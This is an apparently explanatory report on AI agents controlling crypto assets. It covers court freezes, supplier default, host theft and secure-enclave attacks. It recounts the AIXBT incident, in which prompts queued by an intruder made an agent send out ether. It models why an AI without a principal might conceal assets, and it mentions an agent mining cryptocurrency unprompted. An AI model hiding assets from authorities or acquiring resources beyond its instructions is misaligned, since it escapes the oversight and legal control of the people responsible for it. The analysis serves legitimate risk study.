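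Some of the companies that had already frozen stolen funds would not release them without a court order. Much of the order's value is that it turns a private company's temporary block into a legal duty and gives the company a legal justification for paying the money to Binance.

The court set a hearing for 1 December to decide whether to continue the injunction against the 18 companies, and on what terms. The next day, *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) described Binance as still using the court's orders to pursue the stolen bitcoin. This is consistent with the court having extended the injunction, but does not establish that it did or on what terms.

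### Coins under a private key

The order has much less direct effect on bitcoin, because no order or notice can stop whoever has the keys from moving the coins. Thompson estimates that the targeted wallets hold about 21,543 bitcoin, 85% of it in 19 wallets. Binance has sent these wallets notices in English, Korean and Chinese through Bitcoin transactions.

A court freezing order can make stolen coins harder to use. An exchange that knows about the order and helps to move the coins risks punishment for contempt of court, at least if it does business somewhere the order can be enforced. A buyer who knows about the order will struggle to claim the protection the law gives good-faith purchasers. Both effects should lower the price a thief can get, though a buyer outside the reach of any cooperative court may not care.

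The law is unsettled on what counts as knowledge when the buyer uses an AI agent. The agent might read the notice attached to a transaction and buy the coins anyway, without telling its principal. Because the register is public, a court could well decide that the principal should have set the agent to check it.

If a court can identify the principal, it can also act against them directly. In case A it would order the principal to have the AI transfer the coins or to hand over the key, and could fine or jail a principal who refused. A principal might claim to be unable to comply because only the AI has the key. US courts have been sceptical of similar excuses. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple had put money into a Cook Islands trust. When a US court ordered the money's return, the trustee refused to send it back. The appeals court upheld a finding that the couple were in contempt,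 and said that people who create such an obstacle themselves face a particularly heavy burden in proving that they cannot comply.

None of these threats works on an AI in case C, which has no liberty to lose and no assets beyond the ones in dispute. It may still be willing to return the coins if it reads the notice and concludes that they were stolen. If it isn't, the claimant's best option is to find the host. A court with power over the host can order it to preserve the machine, shut it down or hand over a copy of the key. The AI then controls the coins only until the host carries out the order.

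## Default and theft by counterparties, hackers and hosts

An AI system can also lose money to people who have no legal authority over it. A supplier may take its payment and deliver nothing, a hacker may empty its wallet, or the host may copy its key and take the funds. A principal in case A can sue over such losses, but an AI in case C cannot, so it depends on whatever else keeps the people it deals with honest.

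### When honesty pays without a court

In Filan's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains what a court adds to an ordinary sale. Suppose taking the goods without paying would be worth 5 to a buyer. If the seller can sue, the buyer expects to get only 2 from cheating, which is less than the honest deal is worth, so the buyer pays and nobody goes to court. Without the court, each side does best by cheating, although both would prefer the trade to go ahead.

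The economist Avinash Dixit studied trade under these conditions in *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004). The simplest substitute for a court is the prospect of more business. A supplier of computing power might charge an AI $1,000 in advance each month and spend $900 providing the service, for a profit of $100. If it takes the payment and provides nothing, it keeps the full $1,000, but the AI never buys from it again.

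Call the one-time gain from cheating g and the profit from each later month of honest trade v. The supplier values future money a little less than present money. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures this: $1 next month is worth d dollars today, and $1 the month after is worth d². By cheating, the supplier gives up future trade worth

S = dv + d²v + d³v + …

Multiplying S by d gives the same sum without its first term, so S − dS = dv, and S = dv/(1 − d). Honesty therefore pays if

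dv/(1 − d) ≥ g.

If d is 0.99, the future trade is worth 0.99 × $100 / 0.01 = $9,900, eleven times what the supplier could gain by cheating. The condition is equivalent to d ≥ g/(g + v), which here means d must be at least 0.9. A supplier with a thinner margin must be more patient. If it earned only $20 on each $1,000, d would have to be at least 0.98.

All this holds only if the AI notices the cheating, remembers it and buys elsewhere. An AI that loses its records in a restart may pay the same dishonest seller again.

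### Short lives, new names and single deals

The discount factor must also account for the chance that the customer disappears. In any month the developer may switch the AI off, the host may delete it, or an issuer may freeze its coins. If the AI has a 95% chance of still trading next month, d falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The table shows how this and other changes affect the supplier's incentive to be honest. The gain from cheating is $900 in every case.

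| Situation | Value of future trade | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting customer | $9,900 | Yes |
| AI has a 5% chance of disappearing each month | $1,581 | Yes |
| AI has a 10% chance of disappearing each month | $817 | No |
| Supplier can win back its trade under a new name after two months | $197 | No |
| Single deal | $0 | No |

A supplier who expects an AI to lose its coins soon has less reason to deliver today, so the risk of a freeze adds to the risk of default. The supplier starts to gain from cheating when the monthly risk of loss passes about 9%, a level at which the AI can expect to keep its coins for 11 months.

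A known end date does more damage to cooperation, and developers commonly announce when they will retire a model. In the final month the supplier has no future trade to lose, so it will cheat, and the AI should refuse to pay in advance. But then the supplier also gains nothing by behaving well the month before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first month. Salib told Filan that a foreseeable end undoes cooperation in this way, unless it is so distant that the parties ignore it. Trade probably collapses more slowly than this argument implies, since people in laboratory games with a known last round often cooperate until shortly before it.

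Anonymity protects customers, but it also lets a supplier that cheats them start again under a new name. Having to do so would deter this supplier only if rebuilding its trade took about ten months or more.

The AI has the same incentive to default if the supplier delivers first. But a supplier who cannot sue an AI in case C will probably insist on payment in advance, so the AI will usually bear the risk of default.

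Even a known principal may have no practical remedy for a small default, as with a small frozen balance. If a baker's agent prepays $1,000 to an overseas supplier that then defaults, the baker may decide not to sue.

The cheapest remedy is to pay in instalments. If the AI with a 10% monthly risk pays by the day, the supplier can gain only about $30 by cheating, while the future trade is still worth about $865. New payment methods make this practical. Marino and Juels describe one of them, x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Instalments help less with purchases that arrive all at once, such as a server or a legal opinion.

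### Reputation

A cheated customer can warn others. If the supplier has nine other long-term customers who would leave after hearing about a fraud, it stands to lose another $89,100 of future trade by cheating. That gives it a strong reason to deliver even to an AI it expects to disappear.

This works only if the news reaches the right people. In Dixit's model, news of cheating travels less well the further apart two traders are. A small community can police itself, but honest trade shrinks as the community grows, until the community is large enough to justify the cost of a formal legal system. Mid-sized communities therefore do worst.

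Salib draws a similar point from Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, whose examples are mostly close-knit communities where the same people repeatedly make small deals. Large markets tend to combine reputation with law. Someone who buys a $6,000 home battery through Amazon relies on the seller's ratings, but can also sue if it never arrives.

Filan suggested that reputation might be enough for small, repeated trades with AIs, and estimated that his own informal arrangements hold about 80% of the time. That rate is tolerable for low-stakes arrangements such as a dinner invitation, but a project that depended on ten independent promises of this kind would succeed only about 11% of the time.

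Public blockchains give only limited help in judging a supplier's reputation, because they record that the AI paid the supplier $1,000 but not whether the supplier did any work. A dishonest supplier can also pay itself from a hundred addresses to create what looks like a record of happy customers. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal that Marino and Juels mention, would give agents on Ethereum shared registers of identities and feedback. ERC-8004 acknowledges that fake identities could inflate an agent's reputation.

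An AI's reputation is also hard to assign to a fixed identity. If it belongs to a blockchain address, the holder can sell the key to someone with worse intentions, and if it belongs to the model, the host can replace the model while keeping the same address. A supplier who extends credit to an AI because of its record has to know that the same software is still in control.

### Deposits

A deposit gives the supplier something to lose besides future trade. If the supplier locks up an amount B and forfeits it for cheating, honesty pays if

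B + dv/(1 − d) ≥ g.

For the AI with a 10% monthly risk of disappearing, a deposit of $83 closes the gap. In a single deal, the deposit has to cover all $900, which ties up almost as much money as the sale brings in. If only half of frauds lead to forfeiture, the $900 deposit doubles to $1,800.

Somebody has to decide whether the supplier has cheated, which is easy if a computer can check the work. In a reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, one contributor suggests that the operators who run an agent's calculations should put up bonds. An operator would forfeit its bond if most of the others got a different answer, or if someone proved mathematically that its answer was wrong. The scheme depends on other people being able to repeat the calculation, so it would not work for physical goods such as a delivery of flour.

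If the buyer decides what happens to the deposit, it can threaten a false complaint to get a discount. A third party might decide more fairly, but it could also keep the deposit or take a bribe. Dixit finds that private enforcers, like the traders they police, stay honest only while they expect to earn more from future business than they could take by cheating now. An established escrow firm with thousands of customers can meet that condition more easily than an anonymous arbitrator hired for one dispute.

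### Escrow in a smart contract

In an escrow, the buyer pays a third party, who passes the money on after delivery. A smart contract can do this job and has no staff who could be bribed. Marino and Juels explain that such contracts remove the need for the two sides to trust each other, so they can substitute for going to court when that isn't possible. They worry that this would also help an AI hire criminals.

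Escrow works best when both halves of the deal are on the same blockchain. An AI that wants to swap ether for USDC can use a contract that carries out both transfers or neither. It then doesn't matter who the other party is or how long the AI is likely to keep running.

The contract needs an oracle, a service that supplies it with data from outside the ledger, to act on anything not recorded there. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee which source the data came from but not that the data are correct. For example, if an AI buys flour through an escrow contract that pays out when the courier's website marks the parcel as delivered, the supplier can send a box of sand and still be paid, because the courier correctly reports a delivery and the oracle correctly passes on the report.

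A contract can verify only some aspects of digital goods. It can check that a file matches a fingerprint the parties agreed on beforehand, or verify a proof that a certain program ran, but it can't assess whether a logo is attractive or legal advice is sound. If the contract holds payment until the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer can withhold confirmation to demand a lower price. If it pays automatically after a deadline, the buyer needs a way to object, and an arbitrator with the power to redirect the payment could be dishonest.

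Money may also be at risk while it is held in escrow. An issuer can freeze stablecoins in an escrow contract as it can at any other address, and nobody can fix a bug in a contract whose code can't be changed.

### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT, an AI agent that publishes commentary on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the account's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, blamed an intruder who had got into the dashboard that operators used to control the agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the intruder queued two prompts there at about 2 a.m. UTC, and the agent then transferred the ether.

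The database gives the loss as 55.5 ether, or about $106,200, which is usually rounded to $100,000. Marino and Juels call the event a command injection attack, which could suggest that a stranger fooled the model with a public message. The other accounts describe a break-in, followed by orders that reached the agent through its normal channel. These accounts are more specific and consistent with each other, but they rely largely on the team's own statement.

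Allen and colleagues argue that guardrails inside models will not be enough as agents gain access to money and infrastructure, and that the systems around the models need defences too. In the AIXBT case, for example, a more sceptical model might have queried the order, but an agent is supposed to obey its operators, and the order appeared to come from them.

The team paused the dashboard and moved to new keys, which protected what was left. If the person or company behind AIXBT owned the ether, they could have sued the thief or sought an order against persons unknown. Buyers of the AIXBT token would have had a claim only if the project's terms gave them a share of the wallet.

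### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens as completely as AIXBT lost its ether, though nobody stole them. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent as an experiment. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to turn into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet.

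Two days later a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent its entire LOBSTAR holding, more than 52 million tokens. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes.

Published values for the tokens range from $250,000 to $450,000, mainly because the price rose after the transfer. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* puts them at $250,000 when the agent sent them and over $420,000 later. In a post quoted by ForkLog, the agent mentions "a quarter million dollars". SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time, close to the $450,000 in Marino and Juels, but these figures fit the later price better. The best estimate of the value at transfer is therefore $250,000.

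Even that figure overstates what the agent could have spent. The recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens, because there were too few buyers for so many at once. An assessor who values an AI's holding of a thinly traded token at the market price may overstate what the AI could sell it for by a factor of six.

The sources also disagree about how much the agent meant to send. Marino and Juels say $100, while the agent wrote $4 in its post. SolanaFloor's figure of $300 to $320 is the most plausible because it matches both the 4 SOL requested and the agent's earlier gifts.

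There are two explanations of the error. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,000, a slip of three decimal places. In Pash's own account, as SolanaFloor summarises it, he restarted the agent after a crash. The agent still had its notes on disk but had lost the conversation in which it had learned about its 5% allocation. It bought a small number of tokens for the gift, checked its balance, mistook the whole 52 million for the new purchase and sent them all.

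Pash's version is more convincing because he had access to the agent's records and his version explains why the agent sent its entire balance. A misplaced decimal point would have matched that balance only by coincidence.

Pash was the person best placed to sue. English and US courts can undo a gift made through a serious mistake, although a recipient who spent the money in good faith may have a defence. If the uncle's illness was invented, Pash could also have alleged fraud. But a court would have had to consider whose mistake it was, because Pash had not known of the payment. In *Quoine v B2C2* the judges looked to the programmers' knowledge. Pash had deliberately given his agent few restrictions, so the recipient could have argued that sending tokens to strangers was what he had built it to do.

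He also had little reason to go to court. The publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR, which earned the agent fees, and SolanaFloor reports that the agent's wallet had passed $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Finance Magnates found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer.

### What a host can do

Large models require expensive hardware, so the computer that holds an AI's private key usually belongs to someone else. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* describes the problem as keeping the coins safe even if an attacker has taken over the server, and the server's owner has that control from the start.

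On an ordinary machine, the host can copy the key, and it can also delete the AI, duplicate it, edit it, or restart it from an earlier backup. If deleting the AI destroys the only copy of the key, no one can spend the coins. A host that cannot find the key may still control what the AI sees, and could trick it into selling its coins cheaply by showing it false prices.

The condition for honest trade also applies to hosts, but a host that cheats can take the whole wallet. Suppose a small host earns $20 a month from an AI and has a monthly discount factor of 0.99. The future rent is then worth $1,980 to the host. If nothing else restrains the host, it gains by robbing the AI once the wallet holds more than that, and the gain grows with the balance. A large cloud company has far more to lose, because other customers would leave if they learned that it had taken a client's coins, and because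 the police can arrest its managers.

If a host takes the coins, the victim will have trouble proving it, because the signature on the transfer is the same whether the AI signed, the host used a copied key or a hacker used a stolen one. A principal in case A can sue but must show which of these happened.

The host may also be the AI's developer. Salib gives Filan the example of OpenAI's chief executive taking all the coins in a future model's wallet, though by default those coins would already belong to the company. Self-custody would not protect an AI in that position from its developer, which could empty the wallet more easily than anyone else.

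The forum post and its replies suggest several ways to keep the key from the host. A cloud service can store the key and sign on request, much as Coinbase does for its agent wallets. This prevents the host from copying the key, but someone who controls the agent can still request a signature. Another option is to split the key among several servers, each running its own copy of the agent, which sign together only when they agree on a transaction. The coins stay safe as long as most of the servers are secure. However, the owner has to pay for several copies, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the others.

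A third design keeps the key on the user's phone. The phone signs a transaction only if the server supplies a mathematical proof that the agreed program produced it. Such proofs are still very hard to generate for the largest models, and an AI in case C has no user with a phone.

### Sealed areas of a chip

The most common defense against theft by a host is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip designed so that even the machine's administrator can't look inside. The chip encrypts the memory used by a program running there, so the rest of the computer can read only scrambled data. The program can create its private key inside the TEE, so that no human ever has it.

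The chip also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. It signs with a secret that traces back to the manufacturer, so someone far away can check the statement before sending the program money. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, these chips are meant to keep data private and unaltered and to compute correctly, even if an attacker fully controls the system's software.

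The host of a trusted execution environment (TEE) can still unplug the machine or cut off its network connection, leaving the AI with a secret key it cannot use. A program inside a TEE may also obey a malicious prompt, so the AIXBT intruder would not have needed to read the key.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 researchers published several attacks that broke the secure enclaves on the main server chips. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) compares three of them. Battering RAM and Wiretap worked only with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, extended this kind of attack to current DDR5 memory and to the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The equipment cost under $1,000.

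In TEE.fail, the attacker fits a small device between the memory and the motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same memory address always produce the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn from the repeats without breaking the cipher. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this weakness as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a host already has.

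The attack could expose a wallet's private key. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed environments, and a wallet's private key is the same kind of secret. They also obtained the keys that sign attestations. A host with one of those keys can run an AI outside a sealed environment while producing a valid certificate that it is sealed, which will deceive even a principal who checks the certificate carefully.

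SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, and that both regard physical attacks as outside what the technology covers. Schneier replies that these enclaves are supposed to resist attackers with physical access. For AI-controlled assets, Schneier has the better argument, since the key needs protecting from the host, who has physical access to the machine. A full repair would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, according to *TEE Anchor*, so chips already in use will stay exposed.

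The risk therefore depends heavily on where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the device by hand. A technician at a large cloud company would have to get past colleagues, cameras and access logs. On a decentralised network that lets strangers contribute protected machines, the attacker may own the building that houses the machine. Such networks are the most likely to attract an AI in case C.

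Guards do not help against every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from AMD's 2021 generation of server processors, EPYC Milan, using software alone. The chip derives its attestation keys from that secret, so an attacker who has it can make a compromised machine look fully up to date. Before relying on a sealed wallet, an assessor should find out which generation of chip it runs on and who can touch the machine.

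## How the risk changes where an AI would keep its assets

Freezes, seizures, thefts and defaults differ in how often they happen and how much the holder recovers. Frequency and recovery together give a rough measure of how safe each kind of asset is, and this measure depends heavily on whether the holder can go to court. A person who saw the figures might move money or hide it, but what an AI system would do is much less clear.

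### The expected loss

Suppose losses strike an asset at random, at a hazard rate of h a year, and each takes a share L of whatever is left. After n losses the holder has (1 − L)ⁿ of the original sum. If the losses are independent of each other, their number over T years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events. Averaging over that distribution gives exp(−hT) × exp(hT(1 − L)), which simplifies to

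expected share left = exp(−hLT).

If h = 0.10, or one loss every ten years on average, a holder who recovers nothing after a loss (L = 1) keeps 61% of the assets on average after five years. A holder who recovers nine tenths (L = 0.1) keeps 95%.

Legal standing mainly affects L. A bank's fraud alarm may go off as often for a bakery's agent as for an AI with no principal, but the baker can ask for the money back. Standing also affects h somewhat, because a supplier has more reason to cheat a customer who cannot sue.

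The 61% is an average across holders. When every loss is total, a holder has a 61% chance of keeping everything and a 39% chance of having nothing. This matters to an AI that has to pay for its server every month, because a single total loss could end its operation.

### A $1 million portfolio

Suppose an AI controls $1 million, split equally among a custodial account, stablecoins in self-custody, ether in self-custody and a debt owed by a counterparty, such as a supplier it has paid in advance. The table compares an AI with a known principal (case A) to one that has no principal (case C). Every rate in the table is an assumption.

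| Asset ($250,000 each) | Losses a year (h) | Share lost (L), case A | Share lost (L), case C | Left after five years, case A | Left after five years, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodial account | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | $243,800 | $194,700 |
| Stablecoins | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | $215,200 | $194,700 |
| Ether | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1 | $218,400 | $215,200 |
| Debt | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | $194,700 | $151,600 |
| Total | | | | $872,100 | $756,200 |

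The account rate falls within the 0.01 to 0.07 range that British figures imply for business account closures. The stablecoin rate adds a freeze risk of 0.02 to a theft risk of 0.03. The freeze risk is far higher than an ordinary holder's because it is for an AI that takes payments from strangers. A known principal loses 15% of the balance in a freeze and 90% in a theft, an average of 60% when weighted by the two risks. Ether has the same theft risk as the stablecoins but no issuer that can freeze it. The default rate on the debt is a guess.

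Having no principal costs the AI about $116,000, although losses are equally frequent with or without one. The account makes up $49,000 of the difference. The ether makes up only $3,000, because theft victims recover little whether or not they can sue. As a result, an AI in case C does best with ether, while a known principal does best with the account.

An AI in case C would probably struggle to get an account at all. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that agents have difficulty using banks because they have no identity as natural persons. They expect agents that cover their own costs to depend on cryptocurrency wallets.

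The table probably overstates the value of the debt in case C. If suppliers default twice as often on a customer who cannot sue, the expected value of the debt falls to $92,000 and the total to just under $700,000.

Spreading the money across several assets makes a complete loss unlikely. At these rates, an AI in case C that kept everything in ether would have a 14% chance of losing it all within five years. With four assets whose risks are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But if one private key controls both the stablecoins and the ether, a single theft can take half the portfolio, and the chance of losing everything rises to about 1.2%.

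### When leaving a freezable asset pays

Moving out of a freezable asset usually costs something, such as a trading fee or a poor price. Call this one-off cost k, as a share of the holding, and write r for the yearly expected loss, hL. A holder who stays expects to have exp(−r₁T) of the money after T years. One who moves starts with 1 − k and then loses at the new asset's rate, r₂. Moving therefore pays if

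(r₁ − r₂)T > −ln(1 − k).

The Binance thieves gave up about 12% of the value when they swapped stablecoins for ether. At that cost, the right-hand side is 0.13. If ether's expected annual loss were six percentage points lower than that of stablecoins, a holder would need about 2.2 years to recover the cost of the swap.

The gap is smaller with the rates in the table. An AI in case C has a gap of two points a year and would need more than six years. A known principal has a gap of 0.3 points a year and would need more than 40 years.

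But the thieves gave up 12% because they were in a hurry. Novaknown reports that they paid roughly $2,650 for each ether when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. They had good reason to expect a freeze within the hour, and giving up 12% made sense if they thought the chance of a freeze was higher than 12%. A holder with more time might pay only 0.5% to move its assets. At that cost, an AI in case C breaks even after three months and a known principal after about 20 months.

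An AI without a principal therefore has a reason to prefer ether if freeze risk is the only consideration. But the formula leaves out price changes. An AI whose bills are in dollars could run out of money when ether falls, even if nobody takes any of its ether. A fall of one third would cost it as much as 20 years of the freeze risk assumed here. The price could also rise, but an AI with little in reserve may not be running by then.

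Theft also counts against self-custody. If the theft rate were 0.06 instead of 0.03, a custodial account would be safer than ether even for an AI that could never recover a blocked balance. A rate that high is plausible for an AI whose host can read its memory. Alqithami advises that an agent never keep a long-lived private key directly in its memory or files. He also warns that an agent can lose money without any attacker, by making valid transactions based on wrong assumptions.

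Ordinary mistakes could easily cost more than freezes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use a wallet to buy data for a client. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters, a mistake that no choice of asset would prevent.

Human holders don't seem very worried about freezes. Wu and colleagues put the total value of stablecoins at $320 billion in April 2026, although issuers had been freezing them for years. Even among the USDT addresses that Tether blocked, about nine in ten still held tokens when the freeze took effect. Some of these holders may not have known that a freeze was possible, but the large trading firms that use stablecoins certainly know, and they keep using them because they are convenient.

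### Why insecurity might lead to concealment

The formula treats h as fixed, but a holder can influence it. Nobody can freeze, seize or sue for an asset they do not know about, so hiding an asset may lower h. Hiding it also tends to raise L, because a hidden owner has to come forward to get anything back.

Hiding assets usually leaves a known principal worse off. If hiding raises L from 0.1 to 1, it has to prevent more than nine tenths of all losses before the principal benefits. An AI in case C already loses everything each time, so it gains from any reduction in h. This is a good theoretical reason to expect lack of standing to encourage concealment, but it assumes that the AI cares about keeping the money and reasons this way.

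Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that people who live in fear of their superiors' violence "frequently bury and conceal a great part" of their capital. Durnev and Guriev (2008) quote him in *The Resource Curse* and test a modern version of the claim on companies.

In one model, a government takes a larger share of a company's profit the more profitable it believes the company to be. A company can hide its earnings, but investors will then value it as if it were average among the companies that hide theirs.

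Suppose a company will earn $10 million, while the average company that hides its earnings makes $6 million. If the government knows what the company earns, it takes 20%, or $2 million. If the company hides its earnings, the government assumes they are $6 million and takes $1.2 million, which is 12% of the actual amount, so hiding saves the company $800,000.

The cost of hiding depends on how much the company needs from investors. To raise $1 million openly, it sells a tenth of its shares. If it hides, investors value it at $6 million and want a sixth of the shares, which are really worth $1.67 million. This costs the owners an extra $670,000, and they are still better off hiding. To raise $4 million while hiding, the company would have to sell two thirds of its shares instead of two fifths. That would cost the owners an extra $2.67 million, so they disclose.

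The model therefore predicts that companies hide more where property rights are weak and less where they need outside money. An AI that earns its own income and has no investors would have less reason to be open than most companies do.

### What companies do

Durnev and Guriev tested the prediction on 72 industries in 51 countries between 1990 and 2005. They used how closely an industry's value followed the price of oil as a proxy for its exposure to expropriation, reasoning that a government can take a windfall more easily than a profit that depends on the managers' skill. Their measure of opacity combined signs that managers had manipulated reported earnings with two patterns in share trading that suggest outsiders know little about a company. Controlling for fixed differences between countries, industries and years, they checked whether exposed industries were more opaque in countries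 with predatory governments, especially when oil was expensive.

The estimated effect is large. In Venezuela, where property rights were weak, the oil and gas industry was more opaque than agriculture, and the gap equaled 61% of the sample's average opacity. In Norway, the gap was 2% of that average.

The statistical support for the main result is weaker than those figures suggest. The key coefficient has a p-value of 0.09, so a result at least this strong would occur about 9% of the time if there were no effect. The result was much clearer for the accounting measure alone. When the researchers replaced their index of government predation with one of autocracy, the result for oil prices and overall opacity disappeared.

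A later version, Durnev and Guriev (2011), in *Resource Curse*, is more convincing because it covers over 16,000 companies in 84 countries. It again finds that companies at risk of expropriation are less transparent where property rights are insecure.

Healy, Kuppuswamy and Serafeim, in *What Impedes Oil and Gas Companies' Transparency?*, found that oil and gas companies disclosed less about their business in countries with more corruption and more past nationalisations. This supports the same conclusion using companies' disclosures rather than share prices.

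Some evidence also suggests that openness exposes companies to corruption. *The Dark Side of Disclosure*, which covers more than 70,000 companies in 121 countries, finds that audited companies face more obstacles from corruption than unaudited ones, though they can raise money slightly more easily. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* (2017) reports that the harm from openness depends on the quality of a country's institutions. Audits may not be what causes the extra corruption, because companies that pay for them may also be larger or better known to officials.

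The Russian oil company Yukos benefited from openness at first. Its owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, disclosed his stake and invited respected foreigners onto the board, and the company's market value rose fifteenfold in less than four years. The state later seized the company and imprisoned him, officially for tax fraud. Durnev and Guriev describe a widespread belief that Yukos became a target because of its openness about its wealth, together with Khodorkovsky's political ambitions.

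An AI without legal standing is in a similar position to a company in a country with no property rights, so these studies are relevant, but only as a limited guide. Most of the companies hid information about their profits rather than the money itself. They also kept their right to sue, and their decisions were made by human managers, whose own wealth and freedom were often at risk.

### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

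The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, announced in August 2022, made concealing assets through the service legally risky. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly deposits and withdrawals in the service's ether pools before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

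Tornado Cash transactions fell by 72%. Average weekly deposits dropped from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Fewer new addresses used the service, and activity stayed low until the end of the period. Part of the drop may have occurred because the main Tornado Cash websites had gone offline and some exchanges had begun to block transactions involving the listed addresses.

By contrast, the amount of ether in the pools fell straight after the announcement, when many users withdrew their money, but then grew again. In every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether at a time, the average balance was higher after the sanctions than before. Most of the money is in that largest pool, so these increases don't show that the service as a whole recovered. Still, some people kept using it, and they left their ether there for longer.

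The study also looked at builders, the specialised firms that assemble most of Ethereum's blocks of transactions. The share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the announcement. When a judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began to leave these transactions out, and two builders then assembled more than half of the blocks that included them. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than others, so the researchers attribute the remaining builders' behaviour to conviction. A holder who used the service for privacy therefore depended on a few firms to include its transactions.

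Most users stopped using a concealment tool when the government attached penalties to it, which counts against a simple version of the claim that insecurity makes people hide assets. This evidence is indirect, though, because the sanctions made hiding riskier and did not raise the risk of losing assets held in plain view.

The researchers compared the service only with its own past, not with a similar service that had escaped sanctions, so a general decline in cryptocurrency trading may explain part of the fall. They also could not tell where users lived. Many may have been outside the United States and free to keep using the service, which would make the size of the drop more striking.

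### The costs of hiding, and the alternatives

Hidden wealth is hard to spend. Marino and Juels explain that governments can control the points where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, goods or services, and that regulators often require identity checks there, though they also describe gaps in these controls. A holder who cannot explain where money came from may attract more suspicion than the money alone would, so hiding assets can raise h as well as L.

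Secrecy harms companies as well. Durnev and Guriev find that reduced transparency makes companies allocate capital less efficiently and grow more slowly. *Property rights protection, corporate transparency, and growth*, by Durnev, Errunza and Molchanov, uses data from 59 industries in 69 countries. It finds that where property rights were weak, the industries that would benefit most from transparency invested less efficiently and grew more slowly than those that could manage without it. An AI that sells services would face a similar problem, because customers and suppliers want to see its record before they trust it.

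An AI might respond to insecurity by spending early. At an expected loss of 10% a year, $1,000 saved today is worth about $905 in a year, so insecurity works like a negative interest rate. If the AI has something useful to buy, it should buy it now. Prepaying for computing power would help less, because it turns cash into a debt owed by the host, and that kind of asset has the highest expected loss in the portfolio above.

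The AI could instead hold less. A small balance gives the host less reason to copy the key, and issuers have mostly frozen large sums. The AI would still need enough to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues require its expected revenue to at least equal what it spends on running the model, outside tools, cloud services, transaction fees and failed attempts. An AI that only just meets this condition would not build up a large balance.

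A third response is to rely on a human principal, who can open an account and go to court. In the portfolio, a known principal is worth about $116,000 over five years. The principal can also lawfully take the money back, a risk not included in the table. The AI would still keep more on average with a principal if the chance of a complete withdrawal were below about 2.9% a year. Many principals would be more likely than that to change their plans, but the arrangement might suit an AI whose principal had made a binding commitment.

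All these responses conflict with the assumption that an AI will always try to accumulate more. The assumption is partly right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the best result an AI can achieve cannot get worse if new resources only add options, take no time, effort or money to acquire, and leave the old options as good as before. But acquiring resources does take time, and it may provoke responses that reduce their value. A wallet with $1 million gives its holder more options than one with $1,000, but it also gives thieves, hosts and prosecutors more reason to act.

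### What is known about AI systems

As of December 2026, no published test is known to show an AI model hiding assets to avoid losing them. The existing evidence covers whether agents acquire, spend and exchange resources, which they could do without any tendency to hide them.

In the incident at Alibaba, an agent began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. This shows that an agent can start to acquire resources on its own, but it is not evidence of how an agent would respond to the threat of losing them. Marino and Juels suggest that cryptocurrency will appeal to agents for the same reason it appeals to money launderers, which is that authorities find it hard to stop. They present this as a presumption and do not test it.

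*AI Agent Economics* (2026) placed agents in environments where resources were limited and they needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, the agents produced things of value, exchanged resources, supported each other temporarily and negotiated access to opportunities. The researchers conclude that scarcity can lead agents to behave economically without being told to. But the design of the experiments gave the agents an obvious reason to acquire energy. The researchers also describe mostly cooperative behaviour, and they do not report that any agent hid its holdings.

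Other evaluations measure ability. Marino and Juels note that tests of whether a model can copy itself have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. They argue that developers should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability because it is so close to a general ability to acquire resources. A model that passes such a test could hold money outside a bank, but the test doesn't measure whether it would choose to.

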